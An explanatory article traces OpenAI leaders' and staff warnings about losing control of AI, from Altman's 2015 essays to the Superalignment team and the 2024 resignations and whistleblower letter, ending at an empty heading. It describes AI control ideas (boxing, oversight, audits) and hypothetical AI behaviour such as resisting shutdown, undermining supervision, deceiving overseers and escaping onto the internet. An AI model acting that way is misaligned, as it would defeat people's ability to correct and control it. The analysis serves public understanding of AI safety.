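# What OpenAI's leaders and staff have said about losing control of AI

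## Altman's 2015 warnings and the founding of OpenAI

OpenAI, the American company best known for the chatbot ChatGPT, is one of the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Its leaders have warned since before its founding that people could lose control of AI. Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote in early 2015 that machines more intelligent than people were probably the greatest threat to human existence. That December he helped found OpenAI, which hoped to build such machines. Its leaders have since repeated the warning at some times and softened it at others, and in 2026 they combined it with proposals for limits.

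OpenAI began as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025, according to its *Our structure*, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a company with a legal duty to advance a stated mission). Besides Altman, four people have said the most about losing control of AI. Greg Brockman is a co-founder and the company's president. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, led its research until he left in 2024, when Jakub Pachocki succeeded him as chief scientist. Jan Leike and Sutskever jointly ran the work on controlling future systems, and Leike left in the same month as Sutskever. Elon Musk was co-chair with Altman at the start, resigned in 2018 and later sued OpenAI.

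Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people; Altman called it "superhuman machine intelligence", or SMI, in 2015. Alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend, or by values they would endorse. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

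OpenAI's leaders have used the word "control" for two different dangers. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems. The other is concentration of power, in which a few people direct very capable AI and use it to control everyone else. This second danger arises because the AI does exactly what its owners want. A remedy for one danger can worsen the other. Spreading AI widely weakens any single owner, but it also increases the number of systems that might escape control and the number of people who might be careless with them. Altman wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that power could lie either with a handful of companies "using and controlling superintelligence" or with people in general, and in both alternatives somebody would be in control.

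### The case for fear

In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, published *Machine intelligence, part 1* on his blog. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had brought the subject to a wide public some months earlier. Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone.

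Altman described a machine that was indifferent to people rather than hostile. It would destroy humanity while pursuing some other goal, much as people washing their hands kill bacteria they bear no ill will. His argument depends on the claim that most goals could make use of resources that people now use, which he made only in a parenthesis, suggesting that readers would see it if they thought about it for long enough. Bostrom argues more fully in his book that almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter, energy and computing power, so systems with very different goals would tend to seek these same means. He also argues that high intelligence by itself does not guarantee a goal that includes human welfare. Altman called the book the best thing he had seen on the topic, but did not say which steps of the argument he took from it.

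Altman also thought someone would probably give a program the goal of surviving and reproducing, and that even if nobody did, survival would be a useful subgoal of many other objectives. The claim about subgoals is central to the case that people could lose control of AI, but Altman mostly asserted it, adding only that survival had worked well as a goal for biological life. Natural selection favours organisms that survive, but this does not show that a machine built for some other purpose will work out that it must stay on. Bostrom gives the missing reason, which is that a machine cannot finish its task after someone shuts it down, so a capable planner has reason to prevent the shutdown.

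Altman had better grounds for his observation that programs "often achieve their fitness function in unpredicted ways", because it concerned programs that already existed. He said he had learned this as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, but he gave no example. A fitness function is the measure that a program is designed to maximise, so his observation explains how a developer could choose an objective in good faith and get behaviour that nobody wanted.

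In the last step of his argument, Altman described progress as a "double exponential function". He reasoned that computers and human-written programs were improving exponentially, and that self-improving software would improve itself exponentially too. These premises do not quite imply a double exponential. Multiplying two exponential trends, e^(at) × e^(bt), gives e^((a+b)t), which is steeper but still an ordinary exponential. A double exponential, such as e^(e^t), requires the growth rate itself to grow exponentially, as it might if each generation of software shortened the wait for the next. Altman mentioned this kind of feedback, recursive self-improvement, but gave no reason to expect it to be that strong. He was more cautious about how progress would look from outside, saying that it might seem slow and then "go vertical", with things getting out of control very quickly, or that it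 might be so gradual that people barely noticed.

More than half of the post is about timing, which Altman argued most fully. He thought it was hard to have strong opinions about whether machine intelligence was ten or a hundred years away. He observed that people redefined intelligence whenever a program mastered something, as with chess. Human brains look much like chimpanzee brains but produce very different abilities, so he thought human intelligence might come from a few algorithms running on a lot of computing power. "We could be completely off track, or we could be one algorithm away," he wrote. These are good reasons not to rule out an early date, but they have no bearing on whether the machine would be dangerous.

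### The regulation Altman proposed

Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, put SMI "probably still decades away" and turned to what governments should do. He wanted the United States, and every other country, to regulate its development, and thought that the American government would need a new agency for the purpose. The rules had to cover people who deliberately misused machine intelligence, for instance against financial markets or air traffic control, and also what he called the "accident" case, in which someone develops SMI and it then acts unpredictably. He listed five measures:

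1. Governments would observe progress. They would look for groups that were training a significant machine intelligence or getting help from one, and companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to disclose their methods.
2. Developers would work under safeguards. Past a certain checkpoint, the rules could confine development to computers with no network connection, require third parties to review parts of the code, and require human intervention before self-improving software moved forward on each iteration.
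3. The first SMI would have operating rules. It could cause humanity no direct or indirect harm, it should detect other SMI under development but take no further action, and it should otherwise have no effect on the world.
4. Groups that complied would receive plenty of research funding, especially for safety research.
5. Governments would provide a longer-term framework for coexisting with SMI. The most optimistic version that Altman could see was some form of merger between humans and machines.

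Elektor Magazine's *OpenAI*, an article about the company's founding, summarised Bostrom's distinction between two approaches to controlling a superintelligence. Capability control limits what the system can do, for example by locking it in a box without internet access. Motivational control gives it values that lead it to act for humanity's benefit. Altman's development safeguards are a form of capability control, and his operating rules are a form of motivational control. He did not expect the safeguards to work for anything except accidental errors, because "humans will always be the weak link", and he pointed to thought experiments about an AI in a box. Human approval of each iteration has the same weakness, since it protects people only while the person approving can tell what the next version will do. Altman said that nobody knew how to implement the operating rules. A rule against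 even indirect harm to humanity presupposes a solution to alignment.

Altman did not think regulation would hand the technology to another country, because he believed American companies had too large a head start for "a little bit of regulation" to undo. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei, who later worked at OpenAI and then co-founded its rival Anthropic.

### "The end of the world" and the plan for a laboratory

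Altman was blunter in June 2015, during an on-stage interview at a conference run by Airbnb. He said that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world," but that in the meantime there would be great companies (Weinberger, *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm...*, 2015). He also said that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research.

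People have quoted the line ever since. Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* argues that Altman was speaking informally and acknowledging a tension rather than making a forecast, and that people now leave out the second half of the remark. His tone does sound half joking, and the remark shouldn't be taken as a probability estimate. But the second half does not retract the first, and a few months earlier Altman had written, in a considered post, that a good outcome from SMI was possible but "not the default case".

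Altman was already planning to build general AI himself by the time of the conference. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' correspondence, which the litigation between Musk and Altman made public. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". He also suggested holding back a planned letter on regulation until the project was under way.

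The argument depends on SMI being inevitable, but the emails contain no reasons for believing this. If nobody can prevent SMI, a person who fears it can still try to influence who builds it first, and so has a motive to enter the race. Someone who thought governments could slow the work substantially would not need to draw that conclusion, and in his blog post Altman had asked governments to slow at least "the bad guys".

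### Many AIs instead of one

OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December as a nonprofit research company, with $1 billion in commitments from Musk, Altman and other backers. Its researchers would publish their work and share any patents with the world. The founders wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and that it could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly", which could cover both loss of control and misuse. In the copy Conn posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (2015), the founders wanted AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". The sentence on OpenAI's website now omits "safely" and ends "as possible".

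Musk and Altman explained their thinking to the journalist Steven Levy in an interview for the online magazine Backchannel. Musk said that some people wanted many AIs and others a small number, and that "we think probably many is good". Elektor Magazine quoted him as hoping that AI would become an extension of each person, as email and phone apps already were, rather than a large central intelligence that was "kind of an other". Altman said he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, but that it would be open source and everyone could use it. When Levy asked whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil", Altman answered that most people are good and that many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor. He worried that a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else might go "off the rails" or fall into Dr. Evil's hands, with nothing to counteract it.

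So Altman did have loss of control in mind. His remedy, a balance among many AI systems, was the same one he proposed for concentration of power. This works only if the systems are roughly equal in ability and most of them do what their owners want.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander attacked both requirements within a week, in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*. He imagined a group in the 1920s that fears one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb, so it designs a bomb anyone can make from car parts and posts the instructions to every household. The bomb blows up a hemisphere unless the builder gets it exactly right. Alexander thought usable control over the first superintelligence, even by Dr. Evil, would be more than anyone had a right to expect. He thought the race that mattered was between a "Dr. Good", who tests a system for as long as it takes, and a "Dr. Amoral", who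 skips the testing and so works faster. If Dr. Good publishes his work as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on.

Alexander questioned whether AIs would be equally powerful, because there could be a "hard takeoff", a jump from animal-level to superhuman ability within weeks or months. He noted that it took millions of years to get from cows to spear-carrying hominids, but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. After such a jump, it would hardly matter who else had a copy of last month's system. He also questioned whether AIs would be obedient, because of the control problem. Google Maps sometimes directs people over cliffs, and Google patches it, but a system more powerful than its makers might not let them patch it. Tests on a weak version might also reveal little about a far stronger one.

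He granted that openness makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy. AI has advanced through a decade of successive systems, which is closer to the founders' picture than to a leap within a month. But the patching problem does not depend on how fast AI advances, because giving everyone a copy of a very capable system does not help if nobody knows how to correct it.

The founders conceded part of this in private. After a correspondent sent Musk the essay, Sutskever replied on 2 January 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing was the right strategy for the time being, if only for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". A few weeks earlier, Altman had told Levy that anything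 the group developed would be available to everyone. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange between Sutskever and Musk to show that Musk had never understood the mission as open-sourcing AGI. Sutskever's reply addresses Dr. Amoral's download but not how Dr. Good would control what he had built.

### The Charter's promise to stop competing

Over the next two years both dangers surfaced in the founders' arguments. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever refused Musk's terms for a for-profit company because of the danger of concentrated power. They told him that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that his terms could make him the dictator. In January 2018 Brockman urged more work on "the safety/control problem" and wrote, in an email that OpenAI (2024) released in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He said OpenAI should not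 be willing to destroy the world in a close race.

OpenAI published a version of that thought within months, in the Charter it adopted in 2018. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

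These conditions are narrow. The promise does not apply while OpenAI is in the lead or when the rival is careless, though a careless rival is the most likely to cause the race the company feared. OpenAI named no outside judge of whether a competitor was safety-conscious or what its chances were, and said only that the two-year trigger "might" be typical. In the same document, the company said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, as Sutskever had foreseen. In its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI still cited the promise as one of its protections against a race. The Charter remained on OpenAI's website in 2026, but Altman left the promise out of the principles he published that April, writing only that he expected periods of collaboration with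 "other AGI efforts".

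## How the warnings became company statements in 2023

In 2015 Altman warned on his personal blog about superhuman machines. In 2023 OpenAI began to publish such warnings under its own name. By then it had released ChatGPT, and Microsoft was investing a reported $10 billion in the company, so critics could ask whether OpenAI had commercial reasons for calling its technology dangerous.

The first warning of 2023 still came from Altman personally, at a venture capital event in San Francisco on 12 January. Someone in the audience asked him for the best and worst cases for AI, and he said the worst was "lights out for all of us". Bove (2023) reported the remark two weeks later in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both...*. According to the longer record in *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Altman added that in the short term he worried more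 about "an accidental misuse case", and that "it's not like the AI wakes up and decides to be evil". He thought that traditional AI safety thinkers revealed a lot about themselves when they described what AGI would be like. But the argument for fearing AI never depended on the machine being evil, and Altman himself had described an indifferent one when he made that argument in 2015. The line between misuse and misalignment is also less clear than he implied. One reader commented beneath the transcript that if somebody stole a model and ran it recklessly, OpenAI might call this misuse, even though misalignment would be what made it catastrophic.

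### Planning for AGI and beyond

OpenAI set out its position as a company on 24 February, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It acknowledged that some people in the field considered the risks of AGI imaginary. It hoped they were right, but promised to "operate as if these risks are existential". It warned of both loss of control and concentration of power in a single sentence, saying that a misaligned superintelligent AGI could do the world grievous harm, and so could an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence. It said little about how events might move too fast for people to control, except that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and that it expected the final stages to go fast even if the transition began slowly.

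The main remedy was iterative deployment, releasing successive models to the public so that people find and fix problems while the stakes are lower. OpenAI argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so planning "in a vacuum" was very difficult, and that governments and institutions needed time and direct experience to adapt. It wanted to avoid having only one chance to get things right. This is a good argument about faults that weak models already show and that their makers can correct after release. Iterative deployment offers less protection against a fault that appears only once a system can resist correction, because no earlier release would have revealed it.

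OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between benefits and harms shifted, but it did not say what measurement would show such a shift. It supported independent audits before the release of new systems. It thought that at some point developers might also need outside review before training a model, and the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit the growth of computing power ("compute") used for new models.

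Scott Alexander, who had attacked OpenAI's founding plan in 2015, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil publishing an excellent statement on climate change, with firm commitments to do everything activists want once climate change becomes a real threat, while it goes on pumping oil. He conceded that the comparison was imperfect, since any amount of warming does harm, while a chatbot may do none until AI reaches some dangerous level. But he argued that even harmless chatbots attract money and speed up research, which leaves less time to solve alignment. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had recently moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, cutting the time left from twenty years to eight, though Alexander suspected they had overreacted.

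He also thought the case for a gradual transition did not support what OpenAI was doing. Letting society adapt step by step would mean releasing a model, waiting until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could from it, and only then releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

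Alexander then tried to reconstruct better arguments for speed, warning that he was guessing at the company's reasoning. One is that careful developers should go at full speed now and slow down later. If they are two years ahead of careless developers, they can use that lead only once, and two extra years of safety research would be more useful just before dangerous systems arrive than now, when researchers can study only chatbots. Another is that finding most of the efficient algorithms early would make later progress depend on building enormous computers, which is slow and easy to notice. If researchers left those algorithms undiscovered, an AI slightly smarter than people might find them and improve itself very rapidly.

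Alexander was sceptical of both. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's, so no company had gained a lead worth saving. Alignment researchers told him they already had enough work to do on existing systems. The plan also works only if companies that hurry now become cautious later, when hurrying will be more profitable. The first objection is the most damaging, because a developer without a lead cannot slow down later without falling behind. Alexander still welcomed the commitments and hoped other laboratories would copy them.

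### Three statements in May

On 16 May Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) shows Senator Richard Blumenthal quoting Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, suggesting that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asking for his biggest nightmare. Altman answered about jobs and called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another witness, then pointed out that Altman had never told the senators his worst fear. Altman replied that his worst fear was causing significant harm to the world, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He did not repeat his claim about extinction in this exchange or correct Blumenthal's reading of it.

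Altman came closer to the subject of losing control when Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would make. He wanted independent audits, safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, and an agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw the licence. He suggested testing whether a model could replicate itself and escape onto the internet. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he proposed "licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold of capability. He rejected the six-month pause in training that Musk, Marcus and thousands of others had called for in March, though he said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. He said developers should stop when a model failed a safety standard, rather than on a set date, and he expected that they would sometimes have to.

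Six days later Altman, Brockman and Sutskever went further in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which proposes ways to govern systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They suggested that governments could merge the leading projects into one, or that developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year. They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. The new agency would inspect every project above a threshold of capability or compute, require audits and restrict deployment.

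The three still supported building superintelligence because they expected it to make the world much better and thought that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They argued that the cost of building it falls every year and the number of builders is growing, so a ban would require something like global surveillance and might still fail. This repeats the 2015 argument from inevitability and adds reasons for it. But the same reasons count against their remedy. An agency that enforced a yearly limit would also have to find every large project in the world, and its task would get harder as costs fell. If tracking compute and energy makes a limit workable, as they hoped, it should make a long halt at least somewhat more workable too.

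The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the shortest of the warnings, appeared on 30 May. Its one sentence calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories from OpenAI included Altman, Sutskever, the chief technology officer Mira Murati, and the co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. Altman had complained that the March letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and Fortune (2023) observed that the 22-word statement hardly contained more. The statement did require less of him, since it proposes no action by any company. It also doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction, so a signatory might have been thinking of either engineered weapons or loss of control.

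### Were the warnings advertising?

Some critics thought the warnings helped to sell the product. The columnist Brian Merchant had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI was good marketing for an executive like Altman, as the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) recalled. In a passage that Alexander quoted, the writer Brian Chau explained how this might work. He argued that nobody believes a company that calls itself exciting and innovative, but a company that calls itself dangerous because its products might take over the world seems to be criticising itself while still conveying that its products are extraordinary.

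The dates are evidence against the simplest form of this charge. Altman published his first warning in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed and years before it had anything to sell. Marcus, no ally of Altman's, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about these fears was very apparent to someone sitting beside him. But a sincere belief can also be good publicity, and neither sincerity nor a desire for publicity shows whether the warning is true. Altman's motives in 2015 also do not establish why OpenAI repeated the warning in 2023, when it had investors and customers.

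The other suspicion was regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz speculated that the extinction campaign might be connected with executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times compared those calls with earlier ones from Facebook and other social media companies, which then gained a say in the rules. At the hearing Marcus warned of rules so burdensome that only big companies could follow them. Senator Josh Hawley said that industries usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them, and asked why Congress should not simply let people sue.

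Altman answered that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that small companies, researchers and open-source projects should be free to work below the threshold. *Governance of superintelligence* contains the same exemption. It protects small developers, but a newcomer would come under the licensing system just when it became good enough to compete with OpenAI. Altman also saw a safety benefit in having few companies at the frontier, because regulators would have fewer to watch. That may be right, but having few competitors would also benefit OpenAI, which is already at the frontier.

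OpenAI defended building the technology it feared by arguing that others would build it anyway, so taking part was safer than leaving the field to them. This argument holds only if OpenAI is more careful than whoever would take its place and its participation does not make everyone else go faster. Alexander pointed out that OpenAI's advances had drawn rivals into a race and had not given it a secure lead, which is evidence against the second condition.

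### The Superalignment plan

On 5 July OpenAI announced a new team, led by Leike and Sutskever, to align systems much smarter than people. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". They also admitted that "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI".

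At the time, developers aligned chatbots mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The method assumes that people can tell which answer is better. When a system writes code or research that its judges cannot follow, training rewards work that looks good to them, whether or not it is. In a footnote, Leike and Sutskever mentioned two more assumptions that could fail. Models might stop behaving well in situations unlike their training, and they might learn to detect and undermine the supervision.

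Their remedy was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and have it do most of the remaining work. Filan (2023) questioned Leike about this at length in episode 24 of the podcast AXRP. Leike expected AI to take over research task by task, and wanted it to do 99 or 99.9% of the tasks because the work left to people limits the speedup. If people must still do a fraction *f* of the work and the machines' share takes almost no time, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/*f*, which is 100 for 99% automation and 1,000 for 99.9%. The first automated researcher would work out how to align a somewhat better version of itself, which would do the same for the next, rather than align a superintelligence directly. Leike called the plan "somewhat crazy" because it uses AI to solve a problem that building AI creates, but he thought it was the best one available.

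For the plan to work, people must be able to trust that first researcher, and the announcement divided this task into three parts.

1. **A training signal.** AI systems would help people judge work that they could not judge alone, an approach called scalable oversight. It relies on evaluation being easier than production: a person who would miss a bug in a program can often recognise it when a second model points it out. The team would also study whether a model trained on easy problems, which people can check, applies the same standards to hard ones.
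2. **Validation.** Researchers would search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of it in the model's internal workings. Leike wanted to keep these checks out of training, so that a model could not simply learn to pass them.
3. **Stress tests.** The team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them. Leike proposed harmless goals for these models, such as tricking a person into saying a catchphrase, because training a model to escape might produce one that succeeded.

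Filan raised a problem with the first part. If people prefer critiques that merely sound right, they may train an assistant to write such critiques, and it would then only help them find what sounds wrong. Leike agreed that this was a key problem and wanted to measure it. Researchers can plant a subtle flaw in a good piece of work, train one copy of a model to tell the two versions apart, and ask another copy to criticise the flawed version. If the first copy detects many flaws that the second does not mention, the model's critiques are omitting problems it is able to detect. This test does not need an expert to label every answer, but somebody still has to confirm that the altered version is worse.

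Filan also asked whether a machine creative enough to solve alignment, and expert in how AI goes wrong, would already be dangerous. Leike answered that it could work on small, separate tasks without pursuing long-term goals, while the team measured whether it was becoming good at deception or at copying itself out of the company's computers. Filan replied that choosing the next experiment requires understanding the whole project. Leike said he would supply that context in the instructions and let people judge whether a proposed direction looked good. This avoids giving the machine a years-long goal, but it again relies on people to judge work they may not fully understand.

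The goal was to solve "the core technical challenges" in four years, by mid-2027. Leike told Filan that the team should know which techniques to use after two years and have the automated researcher mostly finished after three, if models were capable enough by then. He said that if the team failed, OpenAI would have to tell the public, and might look for more time or change its approach. He did not say that it would stop building more capable systems. He worried about a situation where a model was probably safe but a few experts were unconvinced, and every week of delay would lose a billion dollars in revenue.

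OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike explained that this included a share of both the computers OpenAI could already use and those it had ordered, and he thought the promised amount might exceed all other investment in alignment combined. The amount was fixed, not a fifth of whatever the company would own later. If OpenAI used ten times as much compute over the four years as it had secured by July 2023, for example, alignment would receive 2% of the total. The announcement gave no yearly schedule, and it assigned the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, which many teams might work on, rather than to the new team alone. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman dismantled that team in May 2024, and half a dozen sources told Fortune that the team had never received the promised compute.

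In another footnote, Leike and Sutskever wrote that solving the problem included giving evidence and arguments that convinced "the machine learning and safety community". Leike wanted this test, as well as auditors from outside the company, because he thought people easily convince themselves of what they have an incentive to believe. The test would be hard to pass by assertion alone, but no one was appointed to decide when the community was convinced, and Leike expected experts to disagree about how well aligned a system was.

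On the day of the announcement, Capelouto (2023) collected objections to its premise in *What experts make of OpenAI's efforts to tackle 'superintelligence'*. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, had argued that talk of existential risk from Silicon Valley drew attention away from regulating the AI already in use. OpenAI had said that the new team's work was in addition to its efforts against bias, disinformation and other present harms. That answers the objection as it applies to the company's research, but not Aitken's point about legislators' limited time.

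By the end of the year OpenAI was also trying to measure the danger. Mądry (2023) told a Senate forum on 6 December, in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, that the company wanted to move discussion of catastrophic risk "beyond hypothetical scenarios". His team would track four kinds of risk, including "model autonomy", and was writing a framework with thresholds that would trigger changes in security, development and deployment. *Planning for AGI and beyond* had contained no such triggers. The new evaluations would measure what a model could do, while the Superalignment team still had to find out whether a capable model would do what people wanted.

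## Resignations, staff warnings and a milder company tone, 2024 to mid-2026

Both leaders of the Superalignment team left OpenAI in the same week of May 2024. The company then dissolved the ten-month-old team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups.

Sutskever's position had been weak since November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within five days, and Sutskever wrote that he "deeply regretted" his part and left the board. He never went back to work at the company, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). When he announced his departure on 14 May, he still said he was confident that the AGI OpenAI built would be "both safe and beneficial", according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized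 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Leike gave a very different account three days later.

### Leike's charges and the company's reply

In a series of posts on X, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". He thought the company should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including on security, monitoring, alignment and the effects on society. He considered these problems hard and was "concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). He wrote that over several years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He called building machines smarter than people "an inherently dangerous endeavor", and said OpenAI was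 long overdue in getting serious about what AGI would mean. He and Sutskever had written in 2023 that nobody yet knew how to control such systems. In these passages he criticized OpenAI's preparation for them and did not accuse anyone of releasing a dangerous model.

He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it received far less than the 20% OpenAI had promised, and that this came through the company's ordinary quarterly budget. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused this team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals and that Murati took part in the decisions. The team did publish experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one,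 but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

The terms of the promise are less clear. One source said nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. If OpenAI intended to deliver most of the compute at the end, a shortfall after ten months did not break the promise. That schedule would still have made the timetable unworkable, since Leike wanted the automated researcher mostly finished after three years. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, so it did not offer this defence.

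The sources also disagreed about the cause. Five said the problems got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, by which time the team had lost Sutskever, the one person with enough standing to win arguments over compute. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If so, OpenAI never gave the work the priority it had announced, which would reflect worse on the company than a quarrel with Sutskever.

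Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity (company shares they had already earned). OpenAI had made departing employees sign an agreement not to criticise the company or acknowledge that this clause existed. It could take back the equity of anyone who broke the agreement. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He also said OpenAI had never enforced it and was changing its paperwork. But while the clause was in force, a former employee's silence or friendly farewell was weak evidence that they had no complaints.

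Altman first replied that Leike was right and "we have a lot more to do", 10News reported. The next day he and Brockman published a longer statement, reproduced in full in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. They defended the company's record, saying it had raised awareness of the risks of AGI, called for international governance before this was popular and worked hard to release GPT-4 safely. They conceded that "the future is going to be harder than the past". They expected models to increasingly take actions for users, and said making such systems safe would need "an enormous amount of foundational work", including solutions to scalable oversight, one of the main problems the Superalignment team had worked on. They did not know when they would reach their safety bar for releases, and said it was fine if reaching it delayed products.

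They did not mention compute or explain why they had closed the team. They argued that nobody can imagine every future scenario, so the company needed rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. The same reasoning underlies iterative deployment. It only partly answers Leike, who wanted preparation to begin before the next generations of models existed. Axios wrote that the departures might point to a wider split, but were at least as likely to be "the last gasp of dissent over the firm's strategy of speed".

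### The right to warn

On 4 June thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them were current or former OpenAI employees. The four current employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously, while the other five gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The remaining two signatories, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, came from Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, endorsed the letter.

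The signatories listed dangers ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to people losing control of autonomous AI systems, which they thought could lead to human extinction. But most of the letter is about who is free to warn of these dangers. The signatories argued that AI companies know much that outsiders do not about what their systems can do and how well their protections work, but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell anyone else. Without effective government oversight, they said, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking. Whistleblower laws do not help much, because they focus on illegal activity and many of these risks are not yet regulated.

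They asked companies for four commitments:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or take away an employee's earned equity for such criticism.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let staff raise concerns in public too, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
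4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*. By then the company had changed its policy on criticism by former staff. Hilton said OpenAI deserved credit for this, but that employees might still fear being fired and sued. OpenAI had also opened an anonymous reporting line for staff in April 2024. Its own legal, compliance, security and employee relations teams handle reports of possible violations, so the line did not give staff the independent recipient that the signatories wanted. OpenAI also recognises the right to go to government agencies, but those named in its policy deal with labour,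 discrimination, securities and state law, and none is responsible for judging whether an AI system might escape control.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that people who already feared AI would welcome the letter as evidence, and that sceptics would see another warning with no compelling support. The sceptics have a point, since the signatories described no incidents or test results. They said confidentiality agreements prevented them from doing so, which may be true, but outsiders cannot check. Even someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still support their demands for employees to be free to report what they see.

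### Kokotajlo, Brundage and Adler

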